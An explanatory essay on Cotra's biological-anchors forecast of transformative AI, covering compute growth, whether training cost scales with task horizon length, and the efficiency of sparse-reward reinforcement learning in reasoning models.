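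David Roodman, who reviewed a draft of Cotra's report in April 2020, objected to how it combined its hypotheses. Cotra took a weighted average of several distributions that contradict one another. Roodman argued that they are all attempts to measure the same quantity, and that the proper way to combine uncertain measurements is to multiply their distributions. If one method gives a bell curve centered on 10³¹ FLOP on a logarithmic scale, and another gives an equally wide curve centered on 10³⁸, multiplying them produces a narrower curve centered around 3 × 10³⁴, a value that was unlikely under either method.

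Readers who discussed the review replied that the hypotheses are rival accounts of what the first transformative system will look like, not measurements of this kind. If a short horizon turns out to be enough, a long one won't have been necessary. This reply seems right for the three horizon classes. An average with two separate peaks fairly represents the uncertainty of someone who doesn't know which account is true, whereas a product would put most of the probability on a compromise that nobody had proposed.

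Roodman suggested an alternative that models training at two levels. At the lower level, a single network learns its parameters, as an animal learns during its life. At the upper level, researchers search for good designs and settings, as evolution did, and each complete training run counts as one step of that search. The total compute is then roughly the number of steps multiplied by the compute per run. If a run took 10²⁸ FLOP and researchers needed a thousand runs, the search would take 10³¹ FLOP. In this model, a long horizon applies only to the search for a good learner, and the number of long trials depends on the number of design choices to settle, which could be far smaller than the number of weights. The model also includes both a brain's lifetime and its evolution, so there is no need to choose one as the right comparison. However, nobody knows how many runs the search would need.

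In a 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson used Cotra's distribution of training requirements to estimate how long it would take to get from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that could automate all of them. Horizon length enters his model through this distribution. His median requirement for the final system is 10³⁶ FLOP with 2020 algorithms, between Cotra's medians for the medium and long classes, and he guesses that this system would take 10,000 times as much compute to train as one that could automate 20% of tasks. Shorter horizons would lower the total requirement, which leaves less room for a wide gap between the two systems' requirements. In his model, developers would also start crossing the gap while their largest training run still used a small share of the world's chips, so they could speed up by using more of them. Short horizons would therefore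 bring full automation sooner and make the final stage more sudden.

Davidson's median date for full automation was 2043, ten years earlier than the 2053 he gives for Cotra's model. The training requirements were the same in both. The difference came from higher spending, from AI speeding up AI research, and from the possibility of using large amounts of compute to run the finished models.

### From compute to years

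A factor of a thousand in training cost sounds decisive, but its effect on dates depends on how quickly developers' effective compute grows. Effective compute is the physical amount multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. If new methods get the same result from a tenth of the computation, then one FLOP counts as ten. The time needed to close a gap is

years = log(gap) / log(yearly growth)

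A thousandfold gap takes about 2.5 years to close at fifteenfold growth a year, and about 4.3 years at fivefold growth. Fifteenfold growth could happen if, for example, physical compute grew fivefold and algorithms became three times as efficient each year.

Cotra assumed much slower growth. According to Epoch AI, she expected the efficiency of algorithms to double every two to three years, the price of computation to halve every 2.5 years, and spending on the largest training run to double every two years after 2025, having risen faster before then. Multiplying these gives growth of about 2.4 to 2.6 times a year, so a thousandfold gap would have taken seven or eight years to close. With growth that slow, it makes sense that the horizon was the uncertainty in the forecast that worried her most.

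*What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 review by Scott Alexander, uses John Crox's 2025 report card on Davidson's model to compare the forecasts with what happened. Cotra and Davidson had expected effective compute to grow about 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. Their forecasts of spending and the price of computing were close. They didn't account for training runs getting longer, but most of the error came from algorithmic efficiency, which grew about threefold a year instead of the 1.3-fold they had expected.

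Cotra had warned that she spent less time on algorithms than on any other main part of the forecast. Her main source was a study of image-recognition programs, in which the compute needed to match a 2012 system halved every 16 months, meaning efficiency grew about 1.7-fold a year. She chose a slower rate because researchers can work directly on an image benchmark but not yet on a transformative task. Later research showed that measured progress can differ tenfold between tasks and is faster on hard ones, where more improvements remain to be found.

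The next table shows when effective compute would reach each of Cotra's three medians at various steady growth rates, starting from about 10²³ FLOP, the size of the largest training runs around 2020. Each date is when a training run of the median size would become possible if growth stayed constant, which it may not.

| Yearly growth | Years to close a thousandfold gap | Short (10³¹) | Medium (3 × 10³⁴) | Long (10³⁸) |
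|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15-fold | 2.5 | 2027 | 2030 | 2033 |
| 10.7-fold | 2.9 | 2028 | 2031 | 2035 |
| 5-fold | 4.3 | 2031 | 2036 | 2041 |
| 3.6-fold | 5.4 | 2034 | 2041 | 2047 |
| 2.5-fold | 7.5 | 2040 | 2049 | 2058 |

The short-horizon and long-horizon dates are seven years apart at the measured growth rate, and 18 years apart at 2.5-fold growth, which is close to what Cotra assumed for the years after 2025. A mistake about growth can also matter more than a mistake about the horizon. The medium-horizon date is 18 years later with 2.5-fold growth than with 10.7-fold growth.

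*What Happened With Bio Anchors?* concludes that the choice of horizon made little difference. The forecast covered about twelve orders of magnitude, and the high and low hypotheses roughly cancel out, so a model that keeps only a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days gives nearly the same median. This argument defends the median well but the spread less well, because someone who was sure of a short or a long horizon would have arrived at quite different dates.

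Alexander also writes that METR's tests rule out the hypothesis of a horizon of seconds, because AI can already do most tasks that take people seconds and has moved on to tasks that take hours. But he treats METR's time horizon as if it were Cotra's effective horizon length, and a model might learn to do day-long tasks mainly from short data points. The lack of a transformative model by late 2026 doesn't rule out the hypothesis either, because at 10.7-fold growth, effective compute would have reached only about 10³⁰ FLOP by then, which is below the short-horizon median.

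### Why growth may slow down

Some of the recent growth can't continue for long. A company that triples its spending every year goes from a $1 billion training run to a $100 billion one in a little over four years. Cotra capped spending at 1% of the largest country's GDP, and a budget that is already large would reach any such limit after a few triplings. Developers can't keep lengthening their training runs either, because a run that takes several years would be using outdated chips and methods by the time it finished.

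In Davidson's report for Open Philanthropy, growth slows for a related reason. The largest training run can't keep taking a bigger share of the world's AI chips. Without any help from AI in research, effective compute grows by about 0.7 orders of magnitude a year, or fivefold, while that share is rising, and by about 0.4, or 2.5-fold, once it can't rise any further. At the slower rate, a thousandfold gap takes 7.5 years to close instead of 4.3. AI Futures Project's forecast also has compute growth slowing, in 2029.

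If spending and the length of training runs stopped growing, effective compute would still grow about fourfold a year, provided algorithms tripled in efficiency each year and computing prices halved every 2.5 years. At that rate, closing a thousandfold gap would take five years. But progress in algorithms may depend on having more compute for experiments, in which case it would slow too.

But AI could speed up progress by doing more of the research. In Davidson's best-guess scenario, the last stretch to full automation takes about twelve years without such help and about five with it. Some of that research might go into shortening the horizon. Cotra expected that developing methods for turning long tasks into short ones would take years of engineering, and thought a more accurate model would put more weight on short horizons in 2030 or 2040 than in 2020. Replacing day-long trials with two-minute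 ones would cut the compute needed for each data point by a factor of 720. If available compute grew 2.5-fold a year, it would take about seven years to increase by that much.

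## Is training cost really proportional to the horizon?

Cotra's formula makes training compute proportional to the effective horizon length, H. This is partly true by definition, because H counts everything that makes a useful data point take more experience, so no experiment could show otherwise. But nobody can measure H for a task that no model has learned. If we estimate H from how long the task takes, the rule can be wrong, because a task that is ten times as long might not take ten times as much compute to learn.

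### Episodes, steps and FLOP

Researchers count the cost of learning in different units. Suppose an agent needs 10,000 episodes of 100 steps each to learn a task, which makes a million steps. If the task becomes ten times as long and the agent still needs 10,000 episodes, it takes ten million steps. If it also needs ten times as many episodes, it takes 100 million. With L steps in an episode,

compute = episodes × L × compute per step

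Compute therefore grows in proportion to L even if the number of episodes is fixed, and in proportion to L² if the number of episodes also grows in proportion to L. Cotra's rule already assumes a fixed number of data points, so a proof that long tasks need no more episodes than short ones would support the rule rather than refute it.

The compute per step can rise as well. When a language model writes, it compares each new token with all the earlier ones. *Reasoning Cache* (2026) calculates that the compute needed to generate a long output grows with the square of its length. Generating outputs ten times as long could then take up to a hundred times as much compute, even with the same number of episodes. Cotra's formula leaves this out because it assumes the model uses the same number of FLOP per subjective second.

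### Why a longer horizon adds noise

Noise is the main theoretical reason to expect training cost to rise with the horizon. Suppose an agent acts at every step, and each action affects only the next reward. The training algorithm doesn't have this information built in, so it scores each action by the sum of the next h rewards.

1. The action's real effect on the sum is the same whatever h is.
2. The other h − 1 rewards vary for unrelated reasons. If every reward varies independently with variance v, the sum has variance h × v.
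3. Averaging over n similar actions divides the variance by n. To see the effect as clearly as before, the agent needs n to grow in proportion to h.

For example, suppose each reward is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and a good action raises the chance of a 1 by ten percentage points. With h = 1, about 100 tries reduce the standard error to half the effect. With h = 100, the same precision takes about 10,000 tries.

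*How do agents learn with horizon length, or time of tasks?*, an online essay, describes an agent that plays 1,000 games of tic-tac-toe in a row and only then finds out its total score. According to the essay, this probably wouldn't be much harder to learn than a single game. That seems about right if difficulty is measured by the number of episodes needed. The other 999 games add noise that obscures the result of any one game, but each episode also contains 1,000 games to learn from, and the two effects roughly cancel out. The agent still has to play about 1,000 times as many games in total, so training cost measured in games follows the linear rule.

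### An experiment with handwritten digits

Hilton, Tang and Schulman (2023), in *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning*, tested the noise argument as part of a wider study at OpenAI. They trained agents of many sizes to play simple video games from the Procgen collection, to play a one-on-one version of the strategy game Dota 2, and to label handwritten digits from the standard MNIST dataset.

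Game scores don't rise smoothly with training, which makes it hard to fit a scaling law to them. A spaceship game may take a lot of practice to reach a score of 5 and little more to reach 15. The researchers therefore measured each agent by its "intrinsic performance", I, which is the least compute that any model in the same family would need to reach the same score. They found that

I^(−β) = (P_c / P)^(α_P) + (E_c / E)^(α_E)

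Here P is the number of parameters, E is the number of steps the agent has taken in its environment, and the other symbols are constants fitted to each environment. A small model eventually stops improving, even with more training, and a large model does badly if it trains too briefly. The best model size for a given compute budget grows as a power of that budget.

The exponent of that power was between about 0.4 and 0.8. In Cotra's formula, this means the data requirement grows with the number of parameters to a power between 0.25 and 1.5, a range that includes her 0.8. Hilton and colleagues warn against taking their exponents literally, partly because they did not do a separate training run for each compute budget. But the coefficients differed between tasks by far more than they thought such flaws could explain. To use compute efficiently, a model of a given size had to train about 2,000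 times longer on Dota 2 than on the digits with h = 1.

They suspected that longer horizons explained part of this gap and used the digits to check. At every step the agent saw a random digit and earned 1 for the right label or 0 for a wrong one. The next digit didn't depend on its answer. The researchers then made the training algorithm credit each answer with later rewards too, weighted by the usual discount factor γ. They set

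γ = 1 − 2/(h + 1)

so that the average delay of the credited rewards was the same as in a plain window of h steps. They varied h from 1, where only the immediate reward counts, to 256, where γ is about 0.992.

The noise argument gives a precise prediction here. If each reward has variance v, the unrelated ones add

v × (γ² + γ⁴ + γ⁶ + …) = (v/4) × (h + 1/h − 2)

The noise from later rewards is zero at h = 1 and grows nearly linearly for large h. Other noise, such as which digits happen to come up, is unrelated to later rewards. The number of steps needed to reach a given accuracy should therefore be roughly a constant plus a term proportional to h.

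That is close to what happened when the researchers counted the steps each model took to reach 99% accuracy. The line fitted less well for short horizons and for large models. At very short horizons, the number of steps even fell as h rose, which they put down to poorly chosen training settings. A longer horizon mostly raised the compute needed by a constant factor at every model size. In the researchers' terms, it changed the coefficient of the scaling law rather than the exponent. (The exponent appeared to change a little too, but the largest models hadn't trained for long enough at long horizons to measure it properly.)

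This distinction matters for Cotra's forecast because she extrapolates to very large models. If a longer horizon raised α from 0.8 to 1 and K stayed the same, a model with 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters would need almost 800 times as much data, on top of the direct effect of the longer horizon. If the horizon affects only the coefficient K, this additional increase doesn't occur.

Training compute isn't strictly proportional to the horizon, because part of it is fixed. As an invented example, suppose that learning a task with horizon h takes 100 + h units of compute. Raising h from 1 to 10 increases compute by 9%, from 101 to 110 units, while raising h from 1,000 to 10,000 increases it about ninefold, from 1,100 to 10,100. A forecaster who measured compute at h = 1 and multiplied by 10,000 would predict about a million units for h = 10,000, which is 100 times the correct amount. Hilton and colleagues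 say it is unclear whether the fixed part is small enough to ignore for any realistic task.

The experiment also leaves out much of what makes long tasks hard. It lengthened the window of credited rewards but not the task itself, which was labeling digits, and anyone who actually wanted to do that would set h to 1. The agent received a reward at every step, so feedback was never sparse, and it had nothing to explore. The researchers leave sparse and noisy rewards to later work and acknowledge that these could also change the exponents.

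They also speculate that the horizon in an ordinary task may depend on how long rewards are delayed for the skill the agent is currently learning, and so may grow as training goes on. For example, a new Dota 2 player gets quick feedback on aiming and much slower feedback on strategy. The discount factor would then set only an upper limit on the horizon.

### Theorems about the number of episodes

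Theorists have studied the same question by proving how many episodes a learner needs in the worst case. In 2018, Jiang and Agarwal noted that for every known method, the number of episodes guaranteed to be enough grew at least in proportion to L, but nobody had proved that this growth was unavoidable. They conjectured that longer tasks do need more episodes.

They also argued that a fair comparison should cap the total reward for an episode at 1. Otherwise a longer episode offers more reward, and coming within 0.1 of the best possible total becomes harder simply because the total is larger. The cap still allows the whole reward to arrive in a single step, so it covers sparse feedback.

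*Is Long Horizon Reinforcement Learning More Difficult Than Short Horizon Reinforcement Learning?* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2020) disproved the conjecture. With a fixed number of states and actions, the number of episodes their method needs grows only as about the cube of the logarithm of L. Going from 1,000 steps per episode to a million doubles the logarithm, so the guarantee allows for about eight times as many episodes. Each episode is also 1,000 times as long, so training could take up to about 8,000 times as many steps in total.

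The proof uses the fact that a long episode in a small world keeps revisiting the same states. Each visit shows what the action taken there leads to. The learner can store these observations and combine them into imaginary episodes, which lets it evaluate a policy (a rule for choosing actions) that it has never tried. It evaluates a long list of candidate policies this way. The list gets longer as L grows, but the number of real episodes needed to check the whole list depends on the logarithm of its length.

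Li, Wang and Yang (2021), in *Settling the Horizon-Dependence of Sample Complexity in Reinforcement Learning*, removed even the logarithm, so the number of episodes no longer depends on L. But the number of episodes in their guarantee grows exponentially with the number of states. For 10 states and 4 actions, it is something like 40¹⁰, or 10¹⁶, before accounting for the required accuracy.

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Asymptotically Optimal Regret for Reinforcement Learning without Horizon Dependence*, improved on this by bounding the reward that the learner loses over K episodes compared with the best policy. With S states and A actions, and leaving out logarithmic factors, the loss is at most about

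√(S × A × K) + S⁸ × A³

The first term is the best that any method could achieve even if every episode lasted a single step. So in the long run, a long horizon doesn't increase the number of episodes needed. But for 10 states and 4 actions, the second term is 6.4 billion. A learner can't lose more than 1 per episode, so the guarantee is uninformative until the learner has played more than 6.4 billion episodes.

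All three proofs assume that the environment's rules are the same at every step. If the rules can differ from step to step, the learner must learn L sets of rules, and Zhou and colleagues note that some dependence on the horizon is then unavoidable. The loss grows with √L, so the number of episodes needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to L, and compute in proportion to L².

*PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, reports even steeper growth for the standard problem, with the number of episodes rising as L³. Much of the difference comes from how theorists measure accuracy. Each step in the standard problem can earn a reward of up to 1, so the total can reach L. If the permitted error is a fixed share of that total instead of a fixed amount, two of the three factors of L disappear.

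These results show that a delayed reward doesn't necessarily increase the number of episodes a task needs, but they are of little use for forecasting how large neural networks will train. The proofs apply only to a learner that can list every state and visit the important ones many times. For a language model, the state is everything written so far. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible texts of 100 tokens, and no state can recur within an episode because the text keeps growing. A network handles this by treating similar texts alike, which the proofs don't cover. The proofs also bound the amount of experience needed, not the computation, and Zhou and colleagues describe the first method with a logarithmic guarantee as computationally inefficient.

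### When the agent has to find the reward first

The noise argument assumes that the agent receives rewards and only has to work out which actions earned them. When the only reward comes at the end of a long task, the agent may never receive it.

*Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2025) describes a chain of positions with two possible actions at each. One action moves the agent forward and the other sends it back to the start. An agent that acts at random gets through 10 positions about once in 1,000 attempts, 20 positions once in a million, and 30 positions once in a billion. Each extra position doubles the average number of attempts needed, so that number isn't proportional to the chain's length or to any fixed power of it.

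An agent that remembers its mistakes does far better. Whenever one action sends it back, the other action must be the right one. For 30 positions, the agent makes about 15 mistakes on average and needs about 260 steps in all. The number of steps grows roughly with the square of the number of positions. Blind search therefore causes the exponential growth in steps, and the methods behind the theorems avoid that growth by exploring systematically.

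Systematic exploration works here because the agent can see its position and learns immediately when an action was wrong. A combination lock gives no such feedback, so no method can do better than trying the codes one by one.

| Kind of problem | Episodes needed | Total steps |
|---|---|---|
| Few states, same rules at every step | don't depend on L in the long run | grow with L |
| Few states, rules that can change at every step | grow with L | grow with L² |
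| One reward at the end, random search | grow exponentially with L | grow exponentially with L |

Deep reinforcement learning often searches almost at random. A common method usually takes the action that currently looks best and occasionally tries a random one. *How do agents learn with horizon length, or time of tasks?* suggests that much of the apparent difficulty of long tasks comes from poor exploration, since an agent with recordings of an expert could probably learn a long chain of actions without making any attempts itself. Language models start training with an enormous record of what people do, so they rarely search this blindly.

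### Tests on longer tasks

A clean test would make a task longer without changing anything else, which is difficult. The same essay illustrates the difficulty with several games. Arcade games such as Ms. Pac-Man reset so often that a long game is like many short ones. If a chess game ended after a set number of moves and was scored by counting the pieces, agents might learn to shelter their pieces in a fortress. Long games of NetHack, a complicated dungeon game, test exploration more than planning.

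In *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a language model with four billion parameters on logic puzzles of any depth they chose, where a puzzle of depth 10 needs a chain of ten deductions. The model read a list of facts and rules about invented properties and picked which one of four statements followed from them. It earned 1 for the right answer and 0 for anything else. The researchers counted the training updates needed to reach 90% accuracy. Every update used the same number of attempts, so this count is proportional to the number of episodes.

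The number of updates grew as a power of the depth, and the exponent depended on the kind of logic. The table shows three of the five kinds tested.

| Rules in the puzzle | Exponent for updates | Exponent for FLOP | Effect of doubling the depth on FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| "If A, then B" only | 1.05 | 1.44 | 2.7 times |
| Also "if A and B, then C" | 1.67 | 2.26 | 4.8 times |
| Also "not", "or" and "for all" | 2.60 | 3.12 | 8.7 times |

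If the number of data points didn't depend on length, the first exponent would be 0. Even with the simplest rules, doubling the depth about doubled the number of episodes needed, and compute rose faster still because deeper puzzles also took more text. But a power of the depth fit the curves better than an exponential did, so training didn't show the exponential growth expected from blind search over the depths tested.

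However, when a conclusion can depend on several facts, each extra level of depth adds branches as well as steps, so the steeper exponents probably reflect harder puzzles as well as longer ones. The exponents also depended on the training method. In the second kind of logic, the exponent for updates was 2.36 when the model saw only puzzles of the full depth and 1.33 when the depth rose gradually. Any single exponent for how training grows with task length would therefore need to be stated together with the training method.

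In other cases, extra data hardly helps. Park and colleagues recorded up to a billion steps of simulated robots, about a thousand times the usual amount, and used the recordings to train agents on four long tasks. None of the four standard methods solved all the tasks, and all of them failed completely at the hardest, which involved moving a set of cubes. A model with 591 million parameters didn't solve that task either.

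The researchers blame accumulated errors. Some of these methods score an action using their own estimate of how good the next state is. That estimate depends on the one after it, and so on to the end of the task, so an error in one estimate is passed back to the earlier ones. The researchers tested this by training agents on versions of the two-action chain with 256 to 4,096 positions, using data that already covered every position. One agent updated its estimates from the next step and another from 64 steps ahead. On the longest chain, an error could be passed back thousands of times for the first agent but only about 64 times for the second. The first agent's performance fell faster as the chain grew, and its errors were largest far from the goal.

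Summing rewards further into the future brings back the noise that Hilton and colleagues measured. A developer can accept more noise and average it out with more data, or rely on estimates, whose errors may remain even with more data. The linear rule describes only the first option.

Two experiments with language-model agents varied the number of actions an agent could take before an attempt ended. *Thinking vs. Doing* (2025) trained agents to use websites with limits of 5, 10 and 20 actions. With a limit of 20, it was harder to tell which actions had helped, and the agents learned more slowly at first. They later did better than the others on sites that needed exploring, such as a content-management system, but about the same on a simpler discussion forum. In *Elastic Horizon* (2026), a limit of 50 helped with tasks that involved several apps but made training unstable on another set of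 tasks. Beyond a certain limit, extra actions brought no measurable gain, while the compute for each update kept rising in proportion to the limit. Neither experiment measured how training compute grows with the length of the task itself, but both show that a higher limit can waste compute on tasks that don't need it.

### Why the rule is hard to use in forecasts

In *Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis*, written for Epoch AI, Pablo Villalobos reviewed the evidence on whether training cost is proportional to the horizon. He found that theory weakly supports this rule and that the experiments are inconclusive. He judged that forecasters couldn't use the rule in practice to estimate the compute needed for transformative AI, but he called this a weak conclusion.

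One of his reasons is that developers can do most of the training on easier or shorter tasks, so the horizon of the final task is a poor guide to the total training cost. The other is that nobody can measure the horizon well enough. He saw two ways to try. The first is to train models of many sizes on the task and fit a scaling law. This takes many careful experiments, and even OpenAI had made mistakes when fitting scaling laws for language models. It also works only for known training methods, and forecasters would need to know the horizon of a transformative task long before anyone could run the experiments.

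The second way is to reason about how long the task's feedback takes. Villalobos thought this would probably give too high an estimate. Someone learning to run a company finds out within minutes whether a meeting went well and within weeks whether a new employee is any good. Only some of the lessons take years. But nobody knows how to divide such a job into shorter tasks or how much each one matters.

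Longer tasks aren't always harder, either. *How do agents learn with horizon length, or time of tasks?* points out that a chess program can plan a win an hour ahead, while a robot may struggle to move one pawn without knocking over the others. A long task can also leave more time to recover from mistakes. A manager can replace a bad hire later, so the company may do well even if many individual decisions are poor.

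A reader of Villalobos's review suggested that the real problem was the exponent relating data to model size. Measured exponents ranged from about 0.3 to 1.6, a range that could change the data requirement by more than fifteen orders of magnitude for a model the size of Cotra's. Villalobos replied that most of these measurements were noisy and that he still thought it more likely than not that data should grow in proportion to model size. He added that the multiplier for the horizon would remain hard to estimate even if the exponent were exactly 1.

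He suggested that forecasters keep a wide range of horizons, as Cotra did, and perhaps favour shorter ones, because researchers had already found ways to turn many long problems into short ones. He also thought the rule might work if forecasters applied it separately to each phase of training. Next-token prediction would have a horizon of one token, and later training on human feedback would have a longer one. He hadn't tested this, but he thought fairly simple experiments could.

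## How much does sparse feedback slow the training of language models?

Villalobos suggested estimating the horizon separately for each phase of training, and language models now go through two very different phases. The first is pretraining, in which they learn to predict the next token. Since 2024, developers have put far more computing power into a later phase of reinforcement learning, in which the model may write tens of thousands of tokens before it receives a single score. This phase produced reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o1 and o3 and DeepSeek's R1, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Their training gives some evidence of how much sparse feedback slows learning in practice.

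### Learning from right and wrong answers

The method needs tasks that a computer can check, such as a maths problem with a known answer or a program with a set of tests.

1. The model makes several attempts at the same problem. Its choice of tokens is partly random, so the attempts differ.
2. A checker gives each finished attempt a 1 if the answer is right and a 0 if it is wrong.
3. The training algorithm subtracts the group's average score from each attempt's score. Researchers call the result the advantage.
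4. The algorithm adjusts the weights so that the tokens in attempts with a positive advantage become more likely and those in attempts with a negative advantage become less likely.

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, typically had a model make 16 attempts at each of 48 problems for every update. If 4 of the 16 attempts at a problem succeed, the average score is 0.25, so each success has an advantage of 0.75 and each failure has an advantage of −0.25. Many versions also divide the advantage by the spread of the scores. Every token in a successful attempt gets the same credit, even tokens in a wrong turn that the model later corrected.

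If all 16 attempts fail, the average is 0 and so is every advantage. The problem has no effect on the weights, even though the model may have written hundreds of thousands of tokens trying to solve it. The problem also has no effect if all 16 attempts succeed. Khatri and colleagues dropped such groups from the update and stopped using a problem once the model solved it at least 90% of the time. In their tests, both changes raised the level of performance that training eventually approached.

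More attempts per problem make a rare success more likely, but too many can worsen the results of training. Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *IsoCompute Playbook*, trained a model on problems that it had initially solved at most once in 16 attempts. Its final performance was worse with 512 attempts per problem than with fewer, because too much of the computing power went to problems that it still couldn't solve.

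### At most one bit per attempt

Toby Ord, a researcher at the University of Oxford, estimated how little a model can learn from such scores in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025). He measured information in bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. If a model passes a task with probability p, the average information in a pass/fail score is

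H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

A score that nearly always comes out the same way tells the model little. The maximum is one bit, at p = 0.5.

*bits per sample*, an essay on Dwarkesh Patel's website, compares this with supervised learning, in which the model sees the correct answer. If that answer is one token long, it provides −log₂ p bits. The next table gives both quantities and the chance that all 16 attempts in a group get the same score, in which case the model learns nothing from them.

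| Pass rate p | Bits from a pass/fail score | Bits from seeing the answer | Chance that 16 scores are identical |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.47 | 0.15 | 19% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.003% |
| 0.1 | 0.47 | 3.3 | 19% |
| 0.01 | 0.08 | 6.6 | 85% |
| 0.001 | 0.011 | 10 | 98% |

When a model succeeds once in a thousand attempts, seeing the answer provides almost 900 times as much information as seeing the score. According to the essay, going from one success in 100,000 to one in 10,000 may take about as much compute as each later tenfold improvement. A model that started from nothing would therefore spend most of its training at pass rates so low that scores provide almost no information.

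Longer attempts provide less information per token. Ord took 10,000 tokens as a reasonable length for an attempt by an early reasoning model, which gives less than 0.0001 bits per token. He estimated that each token provides about 3 bits for most of pretraining, or 30,000 times as much. He guessed that a task taking a person an hour and a half might require a million tokens from o3, which would raise the ratio to about three million to one. He also quoted Steve Newman's remark that an AI learning to manage month-long projects would get one bit of learning a month.

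Long tasks also tend to have low pass rates. If a model gets each step of a task right 90% of the time and can't recover from mistakes, it completes 10 steps in 35% of attempts, 50 steps in 0.5%, and 100 steps in 0.003%. *h1* (2025) analyses a simplified version of this problem, in which the model is rewarded only for the outcome of the whole chain of steps. If the model trains on full-length chains from the start, the number of attempts needed for a useful update grows exponentially with the length of the chain. This exponential growth disappears if the model learns shorter chains first, so it depends on the order of training as well as the task.

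### Why so few bits can teach so much

Ord's ratio compares upper limits. He pointed out that a model may not absorb all the information it receives, that scores for partial success could provide more than one bit, and that some information is worth much more than the rest. For example, a model in pretraining learns the exact wording of hastily written comments on discussion boards, whereas in reinforcement learning it learns whether it solved the problem.

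In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) show how large this difference in value can be. They froze all the weights of Qwen2.5, a language model with about seven billion parameters, and trained only 13 added numbers, totaling 208 bits, that adjust the network as a whole. Reinforcement learning on school-level word problems raised accuracy from 76% to 91%, while imitating worked solutions with the same 13 numbers raised it only to 83%. A worked solution doesn't show which of its details matter, so a model that imitates it has to store the irrelevant ones too.

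The training set had 7,500 problems, and the model made four attempts at each in each of three passes. The 90,000 scores could have provided up to 90,000 bits, but the whole improvement fitted into 208 bits. The amount of information in the scores evidently did not limit learning here. But Morris and colleagues acknowledge that Qwen's pretraining data may have included similar problems. If so, the 13 numbers may mostly have brought out a skill that the model already had.

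Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* applies the same arithmetic to DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model that DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning. The model made 5.3 million attempts during this training, so its scores provided at most 5.3 million bits, or about 660 kilobytes. The reinforcement learning took 3.75% as much compute as pretraining, according to Khatri and colleagues. That much feedback was enough to make the pretrained model much better at mathematics, but too little to have taught it English or algebra.

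*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), a self-described speculative essay, makes this division of labour its main explanation. Pretraining provides many bits about everything in the text, only some of which bear on the task, while reinforcement learning provides a few that all do. According to the essay, a model can therefore improve markedly in as few as ten updates, and training it to imitate its own successful attempts works less well than reinforcing them. But reinforcement learning can change the model only a little, so it fails if the model almost never succeeds to begin with. To address this, developers add a phase between the two, in which the model is trained on next-token prediction with text that resembles the target tasks.

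*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) directly measured how much pretraining matters by comparing models after the same amount of reinforcement learning. Models with lower pretraining loss, meaning they predicted text better, consistently became better reasoners. The correlation between pretraining loss and final performance was between −0.93 and −0.99, and it was strongest after the most reinforcement learning. This suggests that extra reinforcement learning didn't make up for weak pretraining, though the correlation doesn't measure how much reinforcement learning added.

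For tasks that a pretrained model can sometimes do, then, the bits-per-token ratio greatly overstates how much sparse feedback slows training. The ratio may be more accurate for tasks the model can't do at all, including many of the unfamiliar skills in Cotra's original argument, for which there is little text to learn from.

Ord suspected that the shortage would limit the breadth of models' abilities. Pretraining on all kinds of text gave GPT-3 and its successors abilities that their developers hadn't planned. He expected reinforcement learning to produce deep skill in the areas developers chose to train, mainly maths and programming, and fewer unplanned abilities elsewhere.

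### Ord's estimate from OpenAI's charts

The bit count sets a limit on learning but doesn't predict how much better a model will get. To estimate that, Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* uses charts that OpenAI published with its reasoning models. The chart for o1 has two panels showing accuracy on AIME, a difficult American school maths competition. One panel varies the compute for reinforcement learning, and the other varies inference compute, which the finished model uses to think about each problem. Both cover about a hundredfold range of compute on a logarithmic scale.

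A hundred times more inference raised accuracy from about 20% to 80%. A hundred times more reinforcement learning raised it from about 33% to 66%, so that line was roughly half as steep. Ord concluded that going from 20% to 80% through training alone would take twice as many orders of magnitude, or 10,000 times the compute. (His readings of the chart give a gain of 16.5 points per tenfold increase, which works out at about 4,000 times. The 10,000 is a round figure.)

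He found some support in a later chart, which showed OpenAI's models rising from about 26% to 88% on another version of the test with 10,000 times more reinforcement learning. o3 had about ten times as much reinforcement learning as o1 and matched its scores with about a third of the tokens. GPT-5 needed a third as many tokens as o3 on two other benchmarks, which would fit the pattern if GPT-5 had ten times as much reinforcement learning as o3. OpenAI hadn't published that figure, so the GPT-5 comparison is weak evidence.

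Ord then applied the estimate to a jump like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, which took about 100 times more pretraining compute. Earlier studies had equated such an increase with about 1,000 times more inference compute. If matching each tenfold increase in inference compute takes a hundredfold increase in reinforcement learning compute, the same jump would take a million times more reinforcement learning compute.

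Early increases in reinforcement learning added little to the total cost of training because the starting amount was tiny. In Ord's example, a tenfold increase takes the total from 1.01 to 1.1 times the cost of pretraining. Once reinforcement learning costs as much as pretraining, another tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. A chart from xAI suggested that Grok 4 had reached this point in July 2025. That November, Ord expected reinforcement learning to grow perhaps another 10 or 100 times before further increases became expensive.

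The million-fold figure depends heavily on the slope of the line for reinforcement learning. If better methods doubled that slope, it would match the slope for inference, and the same jump would take 1,000 times more compute instead of a million.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), a February reply, argues that the slope probably has changed. Ord's estimate comes from a few points on charts without absolute compute figures. OpenAI had little reason to economise on reinforcement learning when it was a small share of total cost, and developers have since found better algorithms and built better and more varied tasks. The reply cites a method from Khatri and colleagues whose curve was more than twice as steep as a standard method's, though at much smaller scales than o1 and o3. It recommends taking the 10,000 figure "with a grain of salt".

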